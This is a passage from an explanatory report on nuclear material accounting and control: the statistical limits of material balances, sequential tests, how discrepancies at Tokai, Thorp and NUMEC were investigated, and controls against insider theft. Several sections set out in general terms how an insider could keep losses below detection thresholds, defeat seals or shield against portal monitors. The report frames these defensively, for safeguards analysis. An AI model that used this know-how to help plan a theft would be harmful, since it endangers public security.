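This dispute matters less for the largest plants. If the example plant accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, its threshold would fall to 67 kg, but the chance of an alarm after the loss of one SQ would be only 23%, compared with 20% if nothing were missing. At the plant that processes 800 kg a year with a 0.5% error, the same change would raise the chance of detection from 64% to 88%. Accepting more false alarms helps when sigma-MUF is close to the size of the loss to be detected.

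### Better measurement

Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: smaller errors in the chemical process area, weekly balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste. Lyman found little progress on the first, because in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1% for a balance at a reprocessing plant. Kuperman and colleagues repeated that figure in 2014.

Some individual measurements can have errors well below 1%. In the IAEA's 2022 target values, the systematic error for volume in the main accounting tank of a new large plant is 0.1%. On 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is 8 kg, so the volume error alone would make sigma-MUF equal to one SQ. A loss would then have to reach about 26 kg for a 95% chance of detection. That is a tenth of Miller's figure but still more than three times the goal, before adding any error in the plutonium concentration, the output or the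 inventories.

Waste and scrap are harder to measure. New types of neutron counter improved the measurement of clean, well-characterised material, but they help little with dirty mixtures. For heavily contaminated scrap, Lyman reports errors of 10% to 50%. With a 10% error, the measurement of a stock containing 150 kg of plutonium is uncertain by 15 kg, and a loss would have to exceed six SQs to have a 95% chance of detection. The remedy may therefore be to purify the scrap chemically and blend it until a small sample represents the whole.

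Some specialists want designers to build accounting into new plants, an approach they call safeguards by design. Kuperman and colleagues think its success will depend on better instruments, lower costs and companies' willingness to let inspectors see how their plants work.

An operator can get the most from a limited budget by improving the measurements that contribute most to sigma-MUF. Shoman shows this with a simulated uranium fuel factory that has 31 measurement locations and closes a balance every 416 hours, or about 17 days. When every random and systematic error is 3%, sigma-MUF is about 600 kg of uranium. Most of that uncertainty comes from measuring the cylinders that bring uranium in and the fuel rods that carry it out. Cutting the errors at those two locations to 1%, while leaving the other 29 unchanged, reduces sigma-MUF to about 210 kg.

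Even an error of 600 kg is small compared with one SQ, which is 2,500 kg of the factory's 3%-enriched uranium. A loss of about 2,000 kg in one balance period would have a 95% chance of detection. The large-plant problem is most acute for plutonium because so little of it makes an SQ. Over a year, however, the uranium factory has the same difficulty. About 420 kg of the 600 kg is systematic error, which would build up to more than 6 tonnes over fifteen periods without recalibration.

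### More frequent balances

Sigma-MUF also shrinks if less material passes through the plant between inventories. Near-real-time accounting therefore closes a balance every few days or weeks instead of once a year. The example plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, so the error in one week's input is only about 1.6 kg.

With weekly tests, a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce two or three false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%, the operator has to raise the threshold from about 1.6 to 3.1 times sigma-MUF. Even so, a loss of about 7.8 kg in a single week would have a 95% chance of detection, counting only the input error. This agrees with Miller's finding that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one SQ.

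Lyman notes that a proper physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving discrepancies. A plant that did one every week would have no time for production. Near-real-time accounting therefore depends on measuring material while it is still in tanks and pipes, and the errors in those measurements may cancel the gain. For example, if 500 kg of plutonium is in process and staff can measure it to within 1%, with independent errors each week, each inventory has an error of 5 kg. The difference between two inventories then has an error of about 7 kg, several times the error in the week's input.

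A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, gives some reason for caution about near-real-time accounting. The operator described the plant's system as fully operational in 2001, but the leak, in 2004 and 2005, went unnoticed for about eight months. Lyman saw this as a reason to doubt that the method had fulfilled its promise. The operator later said the system was not designed to track material closer to real time, so the leak may be stronger evidence that the operator's earlier claim was exaggerated than that the method doesn't work.

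Frequent balances help much less against protracted loss. Someone who takes 154 g a week from the example plant will have one SQ after a year, but each week's loss is less than a tenth of that week's sigma-MUF. Adding up the weekly MUFs does not help either. Each week's closing inventory is subtracted in that week's balance and added in the next as the opening inventory, so all the intermediate inventories cancel. The sum is just the annual MUF, with the same systematic error of 80 kg.

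In 1981 the statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed that when a diverter spreads a loss over the year in the way that is hardest to detect, the best possible test uses only the balance for the whole year. Testing each month separately lowers the chance of detection if the overall false-alarm rate stays the same. Many specialists in the early 1980s had expected monthly balances to be better than annual ones at detecting any kind of loss. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the result also applies to dividing a plant into smaller balance areas, which helps to locate a loss but not to detect one that a thief spreads over several areas. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but later work by Burr and Hamada found that systematic errors did not change the conclusion.

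### Sequential tests

The operator does not know in advance whether a thief will steal material once or many times. Sequential tests use the series of MUF values as it grows and are designed to detect either pattern.

The simplest test is cumulative MUF, the running total of all values for material unaccounted for (MUF) so far. It works well if the loss comes early in the series. Later on, the total contains so much accumulated measurement error that a new loss of the same size may not stand out.

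Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published for industrial quality control in 1954, also keeps a running score but discards periods that look normal. After each balance, the new score is

P = max(0, previous P + y − k)

where y is the latest MUF divided by its standard deviation and k is an allowance that the operator chooses. There is an alarm if P exceeds a threshold. Take k = 0.5 and a threshold of 3, and suppose that five successive values of y are 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.4. None would exceed a limit of 1.645 by itself. The score, however, rises from 0.7 to 1.1, 2.1, 2.6 and finally 3.5, so there is an alarm after the fifth balance. If the values had hovered around zero, the score would have kept returning to zero.

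A small k makes the test sensitive to small repeated losses, and a large k suits abrupt ones. Operators can run two versions side by side, one for each kind of loss.

Successive MUF values are correlated, which complicates these tests. If staff overstate the inventory at the end of January by 2 kg, January's MUF is 2 kg too low and February's is 2 kg too high. Specialists therefore often subtract from each MUF the value predicted from the earlier ones, then divide the remainder by its standard deviation. The resulting values, called SITMUF (standardised independently transformed MUF), have a standard deviation of one and are uncorrelated between periods, so operators can use the same alarm thresholds at any plant for a series of a given length. The comparison also becomes more precise over the year, because each prediction draws on more earlier balances.

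Bonner and colleagues compared thirteen tests by simulating twelve monthly balances at a generic reprocessing plant that takes in 4 kg of nuclear material a month. The two cases below differ only in the stock in the plant, and all random and systematic errors are 1%. The simulated loss is either steady, at 0.3 times one month's sigma-MUF every month, or abrupt, at three times sigma-MUF, all in the sixth month.

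| Test | Steady loss, 40 kg stock | Abrupt loss, 40 kg stock | Steady loss, 4 kg stock | Abrupt loss, 4 kg stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's MUF separately | 7% | 58% | 7% | 60% |
| Cumulative MUF | 26% | 64% | 7% | 5% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 71% | 99% | 9% | 63% |
| Two Page's tests on SITMUF | 74% | 98% | 10% | 76% |
| Ideal test, with the loss pattern known in advance | 82% | 100% | 15% | 98% |

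With a large stock, Page's test is far better than checking each month separately. Most of the error is random error in the inventories, which reverses from one month to the next, so the transformation can remove much of it. But a single balance at the end of the year would have about a 73% chance of revealing the same steady loss, according to the simulation's formulas. The monthly tests may reveal the loss months earlier, but they are hardly more likely to detect it than the yearly balance, as Avenhaus and Jaech would have predicted.

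With a small stock, the systematic errors in measuring the input and output have more influence. They push every month's MUF in the same direction, just as a steady theft would. No test can separate the two reliably from the balances alone, and even the ideal one detects the steady loss only 15% of the time. Doubling the systematic error to 2% lowers this to 11%, and lowers Page's test on SITMUF from 9% to 7%. (The paper gives the stock in that third case as 40 kg, but the correlations it prints fit 4 kg.)

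The percentages show how little a sequential test can add once most of the error is systematic. They do not mean that a plant with a small stock is less secure. Its monthly sigma-MUF is only about 0.1 kg, against 0.57 kg with the large stock, so the steady loss over the year adds up to about 0.35 kg with the small stock and 2.1 kg with the large one.

The tests also differ in how much they depend on accurate error sizes. Bonner and colleagues repeated the large-stock simulation with uncertain error sizes and a loss spread over four months. Cumulative MUF had an estimated 11% to 92% chance of detecting the loss, while Page's test on SITMUF had a 96% to 100% chance. This is a good reason to prefer Page's test, even though no single test was best against every pattern of loss.

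Sandia's simulations of the uranium fuel factory show that an abrupt loss can also go undetected. When all errors are 3%, the results after the simulated loss look much like those of a normal year. When all errors are 0.5%, the MUF jumps visibly in the period when the material disappears. But with a threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate over the year, Page's test on SITMUF detects the loss in only 50% to 60% of runs. It would be more likely to detect a larger loss. Shoman presents this example as a training exercise.

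### Process monitoring, seals and cameras

The remaining replies to Miller rely on evidence other than the material balance. Process monitoring uses instruments that a plant needs anyway, such as gauges for the level, density and temperature of liquid in a tank. Staff compare the readings with those expected in normal operation. If the level in a tank falls by 50 litres while the outlet valve is supposedly closed, they have a reason to investigate the same day, even if the plutonium in those 50 litres is far below sigma-MUF. Bonner and colleagues see this as a complement to frequent balances, because it could reveal unusual operations that send material to the wrong place. It is less useful against withdrawals small enough to look like normal variation, and an operator that widens its alarm limits to avoid constant false alarms makes it easier for a careful thief to take more undetected.

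Containment and surveillance uses seals, cameras and similar devices to show whether anyone has opened, moved or removed something. Kuperman and colleagues report that some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras watching used fuel on its way to the cell where machines chop it up. These measures do not become less sensitive as a plant's throughput grows, so a broken seal is as suspicious at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year as at one that handles 800 kg.

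A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for seals and cameras to cover them all, and Kuperman and colleagues conclude that these devices cannot replace better accounting. An accountant can calculate that a particular loss has a 13% chance of causing an alarm, but Bonner and colleagues note that the chance of detection by cameras or remote radiation detectors is difficult to quantify. A plant with poor balances and many cameras may be well protected, but its operator cannot demonstrate this with a figure comparable to the 95% in the IAEA's goals.

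## How a discrepancy is investigated

An alarm from a material balance, a seal or a camera rarely shows whether anyone has taken material, and most alarms have innocent causes. Investigators have to find the cause while the material is still where they can measure it.

### What starts an inquiry

The IAEA's 2015 guide calls anything that needs investigation an "irregularity". West explains that this is an unusual condition that might result from theft, or one that prevents the operator from concluding that no theft took place. The definition is broad enough to include a camera that failed overnight, which is not evidence of theft but leaves the operator unable to rule it out without the recording.

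Some irregularities appear in the accounts, such as a MUF above its threshold or a shipper-receiver difference outside the agreed limit. Others appear on the shop floor, such as a missing can, a broken seal, or one person working where the rules require two. Finding a can that is not in the records also counts as an irregularity, even though nothing is missing, because the records are wrong and may be wrong elsewhere.

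A trend in MUF across several periods can also start an inquiry, even if no single period's MUF does. The IAEA guide recommends that operators review past irregularities together, in case events that looked separate are related.

### The steps of an inquiry

Suppose a balance at a MOX plant shows a shortage of 600 g of plutonium, and sigma-MUF is 150 g. The shortage is four times sigma-MUF, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

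The operator first secures the area by isolating the items involved and restricting the movement of people and material. Waste drums stay on site so that staff can remeasure them. Staff need to act quickly because people forget what they did and each processing step changes the material.

Next, staff check the arithmetic and the paperwork. They might find that a clerk forgot to record the removal of a waste drum containing 250 g, which leaves 350 g to explain. Then they recalibrate the instruments and remeasure. If a scale was reading 1% low when staff weighed a closing stock of 10 kg, that accounts for another 100 g. They also search the equipment, scrap and waste, and might find 200 g of powder in a filter housing. The remaining 50 g is well within measurement error.

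The guide warns that someone may have created an irregularity to disguise a theft. A thief who had taken 250 g could explain the loss by making up a story about a forgotten waste drum. Staff should therefore find the drum and measure it before they correct the books.

If the search does not explain the shortage, the operator can take an emergency inventory. If an item is missing, West suggests searching nearby and checking the records for an unrecorded move, then telling the security staff if the item does not turn up quickly. The emergency inventory starts in the area where the item should be and extends to the whole site if necessary. If a seal is broken, staff measure the container's contents and take an inventory if any material is missing.

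If theft is a serious possibility, the operator should immediately tell the site, security and accounting managers and the national authority. A later written report describes what happened, what the investigators did and how the operator will prevent a recurrence. In the example, the operator might require a second signature for each waste drum, then check after a few months that staff are obtaining it.

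### Who accepts the explanation

West recommends that a site's procedures specify which level of management may close an inquiry. The national authority can reach its own view. In Britain, for example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) instructs its inspectors to judge operators' accounting reports independently. Where safeguards apply, the IAEA also decides whether to accept the explanation for a discrepancy.

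The operator has an interest in an innocent explanation, because a suspected theft can stop production and put its licence at risk. Shortages at bulk plants also have many plausible innocent explanations, and staff who have seen twenty shortages turn out to be errors will expect the next one to be an error too. The best safeguard is to require evidence for the specific explanation given, such as a measurement of the pipes if staff believe the plutonium is there.

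According to Kuperman and colleagues, inspectors who announce a possible theft or diversion will probably be wrong, but if they wait for certainty, they may miss the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium. The agency has been reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, according to Lyman, and some have remained open for years or decades.

### Hold-up at the Tokai fuel plant

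Hold-up accumulates where powder sticks to equipment or collects in cracks, corners and places with poor circulation. If 500 g more plutonium sticks each month and nobody measures it, the cumulative MUF after a year is 6 kg. The balances would look the same if someone were stealing 500 g a month.

This problem appeared at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, soon after it began making MOX fuel in 1988. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a system that measured the hold-up without dismantling the gloveboxes, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight SQs. A 15% uncertainty on 69 kg is about 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurements could not exclude the loss of one SQ with 95% confidence.

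The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the plutonium and analyse it chemically, but PNC refused. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, Japan and the agency had discussed the build-up quietly for years. The Nuclear Control Institute made the build-up public in 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the institute also asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure.

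Japanese officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue in April. They also admitted that they had known about the problem since 1988, according to the anti-nuclear network WISE International. The officials were probably right about the plutonium's location, but they could not say how much was there to within one SQ, which the IAEA needed to know.

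After the disclosure, PNC agreed to shut the plant and recover the hold-up. It spent $100 million removing and cleaning old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which Kuperman and colleagues note could still be more than one SQ.

Operators can also underestimate hold-up. When a MOX plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg, which would be 31 kg more than expected, or nearly four SQs. European inspectors had reported an unacceptable MUF there in 2002, and about two years later they accepted an explanation based on measurement differences and poorly defined old material. The extra plutonium may or may not have been part of that shortage, but the plant's accounts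 had not shown how much was in the gloveboxes.

### The missing 206 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant

Tokai's reprocessing plant had a different problem. The amount of plutonium arriving in used fuel was estimated, so some of the "missing" plutonium may never have existed. In January 2003, a Japanese official said the plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, 206 kg less than estimated (Dawn, *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant*, 2003). The difference was about 3% of the estimated total, or 25 SQs, and averaged about one SQ a year over 26 years.

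The science ministry denied that anyone could have removed plutonium illegally. According to Dawn, the ministry presumed that 94 kg had gone into waste water unmeasured and that 29 kg had decayed. It suggested that the other 83 kg might be in fuel tubes or other waste, or might reflect errors in the estimates. The ministry revised its figures in April (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003).

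| Explanation in April 2003 | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| In highly radioactive liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed these findings. The waste explanation had some independent support. In 1996 the agency and Japan had agreed on random sampling of the waste, and the results differed from the operator's declarations. Plutonium is also lost through decay, because plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Fuel that waits several years for reprocessing therefore contains less plutonium than it did when it left the reactor.

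Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is hard to measure and the original isotopic composition was uncertain. This doubt seems justified, because an error of only 1% in the original estimates would amount to 71 kg, more than the 59 kg left unexplained. Such an error could explain the discrepancy without any theft. But 59 kg is more than seven SQs, and the accounts cannot rule out that some of it was stolen.

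### The leak at Thorp

At Thorp, the accounts correctly indicated a large loss, but staff explained it away. A pipe broke where it entered one of two suspended tanks in which the plant weighed and sampled dissolved fuel. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) traces the break to a practice that began in 1996, when operators started stirring the tanks for longer, and with the tanks partly empty, to see whether this would make the uranium and plutonium measurements more accurate. The tanks swayed, and the pipe eventually broke from metal fatigue.

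*Culture clubbed*, in Nuclear Engineering International, summarises the official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. About 83 cubic metres of liquid had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 SQs. The leak began before 28 August 2004, and nobody discovered it for about eight months.

The accounting evidence came from shipper-receiver differences, the differences between the calculated content of the used fuel and the content measured in the tanks. Staff calculated one for each campaign, a run of fuel processed together. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company's board of inquiry reconstructed the events.

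| Date | Sign of a loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first campaign, against a normal limit of 0.45% | Staff did not consider it significant |
| 28 August 2004 | About 50 g of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's sump | The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it until the discovery of the leak |
| November 2004 and February 2005 | 9 g and about 60 g per litre in a second sump | No sign that anyone acted |
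| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second campaign | An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected a calculation error and the plant kept running |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% and 9% for the first and third campaigns | Staff requested a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | The camera inspection revealed the liquid | The plant had already shut down |

Everyone the board interviewed had believed such a loss must be a paperwork error. Early figures for the third campaign seemed to support this because they showed no significant loss. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), staff also assumed that an alarm in the sump would warn them of a major leak. But the level gauge had been unreliable for months and was giving a normal reading when the camera found the liquid. In effect,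 the accounting staff doubted a correct calculation because a faulty gauge had not confirmed it.

Burrows and colleagues write that rechecks had shown by late March that the difference was real. Operations managers did not know that the accounting staff were increasingly concerned until the April results arrived. Even then, they did not know why the camera inspection was urgent, and they postponed it until after the weekend. In Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), the engineer John Large criticises the safeguards department for failing to get its message across and the managers for putting production first. He adds that staff often completed the accounts for a batch long after the plant had processed it, sometimes months later.

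The operator recovered the liquid by June 2005, and a court later fined it £500,000 for breaking its safety licence. In *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006), the European Commission formally warned the operator about its accounting and reporting but did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. The Commission repealed the decision in August 2009, according to the Polish edition of its official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

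A theft could easily have been harder to detect than the leak. If someone had taken one SQ, a twentieth of the plutonium that leaked, from the three campaigns in the same proportions, the differences would have been roughly 0.15% to 0.45%, no higher than the normal limit.

### The missing uranium at NUMEC

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed HEU at Apollo, Pennsylvania, from the late 1950s. In 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, checked the company's inventory. After allowing for known types of loss, the Commission could not account for about 94 kg of HEU, between three and four SQs.

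NUMEC suggested that much of the uranium was in buried waste, but workers who dug up the waste found far too little. The commission found no evidence of theft, though it could not rule it out. It thought NUMEC had probably underestimated its processing losses on each contract and covered the shortage with material from the next.

Others suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties to Israel, and some Central Intelligence Agency officials came to believe it had gone there. Shapiro denied it, and prosecutors never charged anyone. In 1978, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the investigations and could not determine whether the theory was true. It criticised the agencies for failing to work together, and noted that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had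 not focused on a possible theft until 1976.

A later shortage at Apollo, under a different owner, gives some support to the innocent explanation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced more than half of the shortage to previously unrecorded losses, including uranium in floors, equipment and workers' clothes. The plant could evidently lose tens of kilograms without a theft, but this does not prove it did so before 1965.

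### Error, loss inside the plant or theft

| Case | Discrepancy | How long the accounts could not settle the cause | Cause | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | 69 kg of plutonium | About eight years | Mostly hold-up | Opening and cleaning the gloveboxes |
| Tokai reprocessing plant | 206 kg of plutonium | 26 years, and still open for 59 kg | Waste, decay and probably errors in the estimates | Waste sampling and recalculation, in part |
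| Thorp | About 160 kg of plutonium, with some 20 tonnes of uranium | About eight months | Leak inside the plant | A camera inspection |
| NUMEC | About 94 kg of HEU | Since 1965 | Disputed between processing losses and theft | Nothing |

Only NUMEC remains a serious case of suspected theft. At the Tokai fuel plant and at Thorp, the material was still in the building, and staff resolved the discrepancies by searching for it. The accounts helped in both cases by showing that something was wrong and roughly where. Thorp's accounts gave a clear signal about five weeks before the discovery, so better communication could have shortened the last part of the delay. It would not have helped at the Tokai fuel plant, where everyone involved knew about the discrepancy but disagreed about whether to pay to resolve it.

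Delay also destroys evidence. By the time the Federal Bureau of Investigation investigated the possible theft at Apollo, the plant had changed owners and had processed uranium for another decade.

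## How accounting and control detect theft by insiders

Fences and guards keep unauthorised people out of a nuclear site, but they do much less to stop insiders. The IAEA describes an insider as someone with authorised access, knowledge of operations or sensitive information, and time to carry out a theft. Insiders may be managers, maintenance contractors, temporary workers or even guards.

An insider can wait for a good moment to steal, such as a day when a camera is under repair, and can test the controls beforehand. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) advises investigators to consider whether someone caused an irregularity just to see how quickly anyone would notice.

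### Authorisation, the two-person rule and separation of duties

Managers decide in advance who may enter each area, which items they may handle and what they may do with them. If a worker who has permission to move one container takes a different one, anyone who compares the move with the permit can see the discrepancy at once. But this comparison doesn't reveal a theft that looks like the permitted job. For example, a worker who is allowed to blend powders could replace some plutonium oxide with an equal weight of ordinary powder.

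Authorisation also fails if the lists are out of date, so the site has to withdraw access promptly from people who change jobs or leave. Emergencies weaken control too, because everyone hurries out without the usual checks and firefighters may come in. The IAEA recommends planning for this, such as by checking evacuated staff with radiation monitors.

Under the two-person rule, nobody works alone with sensitive material. Each person can detect a theft by the other immediately, provided that they can clearly see both the other person and the material and know enough to recognise a wrong action. An escort who has never worked at a glovebox might watch a theft without realising it. Sites can reinforce the rule by fitting vault doors with two locks and letting no one hold both keys. The rule fails if the two people conspire, and it probably weakens when colleagues trust each other too much to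 keep watching.

Separation of duties means dividing a task among people who act independently. For example, one person calibrates a scale and weighs a container, and another enters the result in the records. A worker who packs material for shipment should not be able to record the shipment without confirmation from the accounting staff. This control detects theft more slowly than a watching colleague would, because a discrepancy appears only when the second person does their part. Conspirators can defeat it too, but the thief would have to recruit someone in another job, who might report the attempt.

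### Seals and checks on stored items

A seal shows that someone may have opened a can, but it does not stop anyone from doing so. Staff can detect tampering with an ordinary seal only when they next inspect it, which could be weeks later. Some electronic seals send radio signals to a server and can trigger an alarm almost at once if someone breaks them or they stop responding.

A thief might replace a seal with a duplicate, remove it and put it back, or alter its number. The IAEA considers lead and wax seals unsuitable because they are easy to copy or defeat. It recommends using seals with the site's logo and a unique number, and having two people present whenever anyone applies, checks or removes one. Staff should lock up and count the unused seals and destroy the old ones. They also have to guard each can between weighing and sealing, because if someone removes powder in that interval,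 the sealed can will hold less than its recorded weight.

An imperfect seal can still be useful in an area where a thief would have few tools and only a few minutes. But a thief who defeats the seal and changes the records to match what is left in the can may go unnoticed until someone remeasures the contents or the next physical inventory shows a shortage.

Between inventories, staff can check a random sample of items for their location, identity and seals, without interrupting production. This is called item monitoring. The IAEA's 2019 guide gives a formula for the size of the sample:

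n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and d is the smallest number of items that would add up to the quantity of concern. Suppose a store has 1,000 items with 100 g of uranium-235 in each, and the operator wants a 99% chance of detecting the loss of 5 kg. A thief would have to take 50 items, so d is 50, β is 0.01 and n, the number of items to check, is 88.

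If only one item is missing, the same sample has just an 8.8% chance of including it. But the item stays missing, so staff who check a new random sample of 88 every month have about a 67% chance of noticing the theft within a year. These figures assume that staff can recognise a theft when they check the right item. A can with a convincing counterfeit seal would pass a visual check however often staff selected it.

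### Monitoring material during processing

Powder in a machine has no seal or item number to check. The operator can instead divide the process into units, such as a single tank or a production line, and compare what goes into each with what comes out. Some material always sticks to the equipment or becomes scrap, so the operator has to know how large a difference is normal. Once the process is stable, this comparison can reveal an unusual loss after each batch, long before the next inventory.

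The IAEA gives the example of a unit that mills, sieves and blends plutonium and uranium oxide powder. The average difference is 1,539 g per batch, with a standard deviation of 483 g. If the alarm limits are 1.65 standard deviations above and below the average, the operator investigates any difference below 742 g or above 2,336 g. (The guide prints the lower limit as 772 g and says that 95% of normal results fall inside the limits, but the correct share is about 90%.)

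This test would miss many thefts. It would have only about a 27% chance of raising an alarm if someone took 500 g of powder from a batch, and a theft would have to reach about 1.6 kg for a 95% chance. The IAEA therefore suggests smaller units or better measurements where normal differences are large or vary widely. Process monitoring is also unsuitable for many research laboratories, which rarely repeat a process often enough to establish what is normal.

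### Portal monitors and other exits

Radiation portal monitors check people and vehicles as they leave. The alarm sounds within seconds, but someone has to be there to stop the person who set it off. The alarm threshold has to be high enough that natural background radiation does not constantly trigger the alarm. The IAEA recommends keeping the threshold secret, since an insider who knew it could carry out slightly less than the amount that triggers the alarm each time. It also recommends testing the threshold periodically in case someone has changed it.

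A thief can also hide the radiation with metal shielding. Sites therefore use metal detectors alongside the portal monitors to keep people from bringing shielding in and to find it on people leaving.

Monitoring a door is of little use if someone can pass material through a nearby window. Drains, ventilation ducts, emergency exits and waste containers need attention too, and the IAEA suggests covering windows and ducts with fine metal mesh. When workers clean a pool that holds used reactor fuel, all the waste is highly radioactive, so a monitor may not distinguish a piece of fuel from other waste, and someone who can recognise fuel has to watch the work.

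Poor coordination can disable several of these controls at once. If one team services the portal monitors while another repairs the cameras in the same area, an insider who knows this has an opportunity to steal material.

### Why accounting staff are also possible insiders

Accounting staff know where the most valuable material is, how much missing material could pass as measurement error, and which explanations for a shortage sound plausible. A dishonest accountant is therefore unusually well placed to conceal a theft spread over a long time, even though an honest accounting department is the best protection against one.

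Facilities should keep the accountants separate from the guards, mainly so that nobody can both alter the ledger and get material past the gate. The two departments should still work together, and the IAEA recommends involving both when staff open a material area at the start of a shift or secure it at the end.

Accounting should also be independent of production, since even honest production managers have a reason to prefer innocent explanations for shortages. The IAEA therefore recommends that the head of accounting be independent of the departments that handle material and be able to speak directly to the site's general manager. The US Department of Energy (DOE) order *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023, amended April 2024) makes independence from operations compulsory at the department's more sensitive sites. It also forbids giving anyone sole authority to audit information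 they are responsible for.

Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, the accounting and control system at a licensed civilian plant that handles the most sensitive material must be able to detect false records that could conceal a theft by any one employee, whatever their position. It must also be able to detect false records when two people conspire, one with accounting duties and the other with responsibility or control in both the accounting and the physical protection systems. The rules, which appear in the eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, do not require protection against larger conspiracies.

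### Abrupt and protracted theft

An insider who steals 2 kg of plutonium all at once has to pass the controls only once, but the loss is large. An item check may reveal a missing can within days, and 2 kg missing from a process unit would probably exceed the normal difference for a batch. A colleague or a portal monitor might also detect the theft as it happens.

Taking 20 g at a time makes each loss much harder to detect, because it could easily fall within the normal variation of a process unit. A worker at the Luch plant in Russia stole uranium this way in 1992. The operator then has to look for a trend in the process differences or a growing total of material unaccounted for (MUF). West calls the accounting and control system the primary way to detect protracted theft. As the earlier examples show, however, detecting it from the accounts may take months, and at a large plant it may never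 be detected.

Protracted theft is risky for a different reason, which is that the thief has to pass the controls repeatedly. Stealing 2 kg at 20 g a time takes 100 removals. If colleagues, cameras and portal monitors together have a 3% chance of detecting each removal, and these chances are independent, they have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one. The chances may not be independent, however, because a thief who has found an unmonitored drain may be as safe using it the hundredth time as the first.

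Operators can force a thief to make more trips by limiting how much material is out of the vault at any time. According to the IAEA, this may make some thefts take too long to be practical.

Whether a theft counts as abrupt or protracted depends on how often staff test the material. US regulations define an abrupt loss as one that occurs between two consecutive tests of the same unit of material, according to the eCFR. A theft spread over two days is therefore normally abrupt if the operator tests weekly, but may be protracted if it tests daily.

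### Categories of material

Full controls on every gram would be expensive, so governments apply stricter controls to material that would be more useful to a thief. The IAEA's physical protection recommendations put 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in Category I, the highest. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III. Category I material that is not in use should be kept in a strongroom, and the two-person rule should apply whenever anyone opens the strongroom. Low-enriched uranium may need much less protection.

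DOE also considers the form of the material. Plutonium metal reaches Category I at 2 kg, but plutonium oxide only at 6 kg, because a thief would have to do more work to use the oxide in a weapon. Each of the four cans of oxide in the earlier example held 2 kg of plutonium, so one can would be in Category I on the IAEA's scale, but three cans would be needed to reach it on DOE's.

A thief might combine material from several places, and DOE has a rule for adding different forms together. Each kilogram of plutonium in oxide counts as a third of a kilogram of metal. A building with 1 kg of plutonium as metal and 3 kg as oxide therefore has an effective quantity of 2 kg and is in Category I, although each stock alone would be in Category II.

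### Detection limits in the United States

The NRC's limits are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The strictest apply to sites licensed to hold at least five "formula kilograms" of plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU, with exceptions that include reactors and reprocessing plants. Each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts as 2.5 g of uranium-235, so five formula kilograms is 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. Category I on the IAEA's scale begins at the same amounts.

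The rules divide the material further. Category IA is, roughly, material that could go directly into a weapon and that one person could carry out unnoticed. Category IB is the rest. The text in force on 13 August 2026 sets these limits for detecting a loss of five formula kilograms:

| Type of loss | Minimum chance of detection | Time limit, Category IA | Time limit, Category IB |
|---|---|---|---|
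| Abrupt loss from a process unit | 95% | 3 working days | 7 days |
| Items missing from a vault or isolated controlled area | 99% | 30 days | 60 days |
| Items missing elsewhere in the material access area, with some exceptions | 99% | 3 working days | 7 days |

The operator must also investigate smaller discrepancies in a process unit if they exceed both 25 g and three standard deviations. It normally takes a full physical inventory at least every six months and then has 45 days to calculate the result. It must investigate if the MUF exceeds three times its standard error and is also above 200 g of plutonium or 300 g of uranium-235 in HEU.

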